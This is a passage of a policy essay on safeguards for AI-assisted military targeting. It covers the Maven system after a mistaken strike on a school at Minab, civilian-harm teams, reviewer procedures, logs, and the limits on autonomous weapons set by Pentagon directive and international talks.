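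### The civilian-harm teams

Finding out what a building is used for now takes a second check on separate data, because dates and expiry rules can't show it. The two-sensor rule for nuclear warnings rests on the same principle. American targeting had moved in this direction before 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the improvements included multiple intelligence sources, teams to advise on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike.

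The Pentagon formalised much of this in August 2022, in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan developed work begun under the first Trump administration and included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk, according to Crootof. Around 200 people worked on the mission, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. They were meant to map where civilians were in real time and to assess the harm after an attack, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

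A civilian-harm team makes a good second check because it starts with a different question from the targeting staff. Targeting staff ask what the enemy has at a location, and the answer is in the target database. The civilian-harm team asks where a town's people live, study and get medical treatment, which leads it to school listings, aid organisations and recent pictures. In Belgrade, a team mapping protected buildings would have had a reason to look for the embassy.

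The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Most commands kept no more than one adviser, though Centcom later refilled a few of the posts it had cut. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist and senior adviser at the new centre, lost his job in the cuts. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of these officials may have had a stake in the programme, and it hardly lasted long enough for anyone to measure its results.

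Checking every target would take a modest number of staff for a military as large as that of the United States. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. A separate check of each target would need five people on twelve-hour shifts if it took ten minutes, and 29 if it took an hour. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September.

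### What the new Maven checks

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence (publicly available information) and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

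The software provides independent corroboration only when it compares an entry with a source that could be right when MIDB is wrong, such as a satellite picture from last week or a business listing. Finding that an entry relies on a seven-year-old picture shows that the entry is weak but adds no new information about the building. Agreement with another record that also came from MIDB adds nothing either. The same program may therefore provide corroboration for one site and none for the next. Reviewers need to know which, so the screen should distinguish "searched school listings, found nothing" from "did not search".

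Using one program to interpret data from separate sources can also make those sources less useful as checks on each other. A model that reads the label "naval facility" before it examines a picture might mistake a school yard for a parade ground. Palantir could reduce this risk by having the program describe the picture before it receives the label. A fault in the program could still affect every site, so people should check a random sample of sites themselves.

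Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school, the wrong entry stays in MIDB until a person changes it, and anyone who uses MIDB without Maven will still see it listed as a naval facility.

Apparently no public figure shows how many wrong entries the new functions catch. Centcom could find out by running them on the target list as it stood before the war, then counting both the errors they found and the valid targets they wrongly flagged. A fair test would need known errors besides the Minab school, which the functions ought to find because it was the reason for building them. Such a test matters because faster software does not necessarily spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

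### Looking before reading the label

People who know what a building is supposed to be tend to see it that way. To avoid this, a reviewer can study the pictures and reports first, write down what he thinks the site is, and only then see the machine's recommendation. Satellite pictures from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard at Minab, according to Sofokleous10. A reviewer asked to identify the building might well have said it was a school. He could more easily have missed the people in the yard if he had been asked whether a naval facility was still there.

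The aircraft experiments used this order but did not compare it with the reverse, so they support it only indirectly. This order also takes longer, since forming an opinion may take minutes while approving one takes seconds. It does not help if a building's use cannot be seen from above, as in Belgrade.

A staff with too little time could review a random sample this way. Supervisors could also mix in sites whose status they already know, such as schools and working bases, and count how many each reviewer gets right. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see. The known sites add a few percent to the workload and let the commander learn how often his reviewers catch an error.

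### Objections that need an answer

In Belgrade, the Gulf of Tonkin and Minab, somebody had doubts before the attack, but it went ahead anyway. A stronger rule would block approval until a named officer outside the team that proposed the target had answered any objection in writing. The objection would also stay attached to the database entry, so a note from 2019 would still be there in 2026. If a doubt was serious, the commander could send a trusted officer to look into it, as Napoleon did in the practice known as the "directed telescope".

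Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards.

If analysts object to 20 targets in 1,000 and each objection takes two hours to answer, the whole list needs 40 hours (again with invented figures). The workload would rise sharply if analysts objected to everything to protect themselves from blame. Supervisors could discourage that by tracking how many of each analyst's objections turn out to be justified.

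A written rule offers little protection if senior leaders punish unwelcome findings. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the assessment outraged the White House and Hegseth, and that the agency's director later lost his job; other analysts almost certainly noticed.

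### Records that people can use

Logs can settle disputes about who knew what, and they help an army avoid repeating a mistake. A useful log records the data and recommendation each reviewer saw, any warning he overrode, and how long he spent on the target. Commanders can use the review times during a war as well as afterwards. If half the reviews last less than 20 seconds, for example, those reviewers are not really checking the targets. Storing the logs is cheap, but analysts need time to study them.

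The Minab findings were available early, but few people could use them. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the standard battle damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had struck the school. The third stage, a full study of the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Centcom also restricted the results of the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the results could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

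A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could. Even if the official is right, investigators can keep witness statements confidential and still tell every targeting staff to recheck old entries for locations in towns.

### Limits on area and time

Nobody reviews a particular target when an autonomous weapon attacks it, so most of these safeguards have to operate before launch. Limits on the area and the time reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters:

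expected wrongful attacks = civilian vehicles per hour × hours × chance of misidentifying each one

Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour enter the area and the weapon mistakes one in 200 for a target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then 0.1 for a two-hour mission and 1.2 for a 24-hour mission.

Shorter missions also find fewer enemy vehicles. If tanks and tractors arrive at steady rates, halving the mission time halves the attacks on both. The time limit is most useful when the commander can choose hours with little civilian traffic.

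### Which systems the rules cover

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this kind. Under its January 2023 version, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask its operator for further input. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks.

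In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether a new version of the directive is in force.

The 2023 directive applies to weapons, so it generally does not cover programs like Maven that recommend targets to people. Those programs come under the American doctrine on joint targeting, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the revision, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also contains new material on civilian harm and, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a warning against relying too heavily on AI outputs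 without human control. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Outsiders can't easily compare that statement with the revised doctrine because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they will use auditable methods and data, test systems for as long as they are in use, and train users well enough to reduce automation bias. These commitments match several of the safeguards above, but they are voluntary and nobody inspects compliance.

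Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

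About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

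| Rule | Status | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Binding law | Yes | Yes, through the people who use them |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes | Generally no |
| American joint targeting doctrine | Military guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Political declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Talks under the weapons convention | Instrument due by 2028, possibly not binding | Yes | No |

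The international talks would therefore leave out the systems in the Minab and Lavender cases, where people approved each target. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have required anyone to check the Minab entry.

### When delay costs lives

The military objection to more checking is that it can take too long in combat. A missile launcher may fire before a second analyst has looked at it, and soldiers under attack may die while a staff officer answers an objection. The revised American doctrine gives a similar reason for more automation, which is that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Critics at a September hearing in Washington had the opposite worry, that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

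The objection is strongest for targets that appear during operations. Suppose a commander has a 2 percent doubt about a launcher that will probably fire within ten minutes, and a second check takes 20 minutes. If he waits for the check, the launcher will probably fire first, and its missile may kill more people than a mistaken strike would. If he has the same doubt about a storehouse that will still be there tomorrow, waiting would do very little harm.

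Before the war with Iran, analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That was a sensible use of scarce time, but the sites where a strike could most easily wait were checked the least. Centcom could have struck the updated targets on the first day and held back the old entries until someone had checked them. Surprise is a fair reason not to wait only for targets such as a headquarters or parked aircraft, since people and equipment move once the bombing starts. Most of the work on deliberate targets can also be done before a war, without delaying any strikes.

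Preparation can make some checks on urgent targets almost instant. A commander can check a target in seconds against a map of schools and hospitals that took weeks to compile. A commander can also ask anyone who claims urgency how many minutes remain and why, which would have been hard to answer in Uruzgan.
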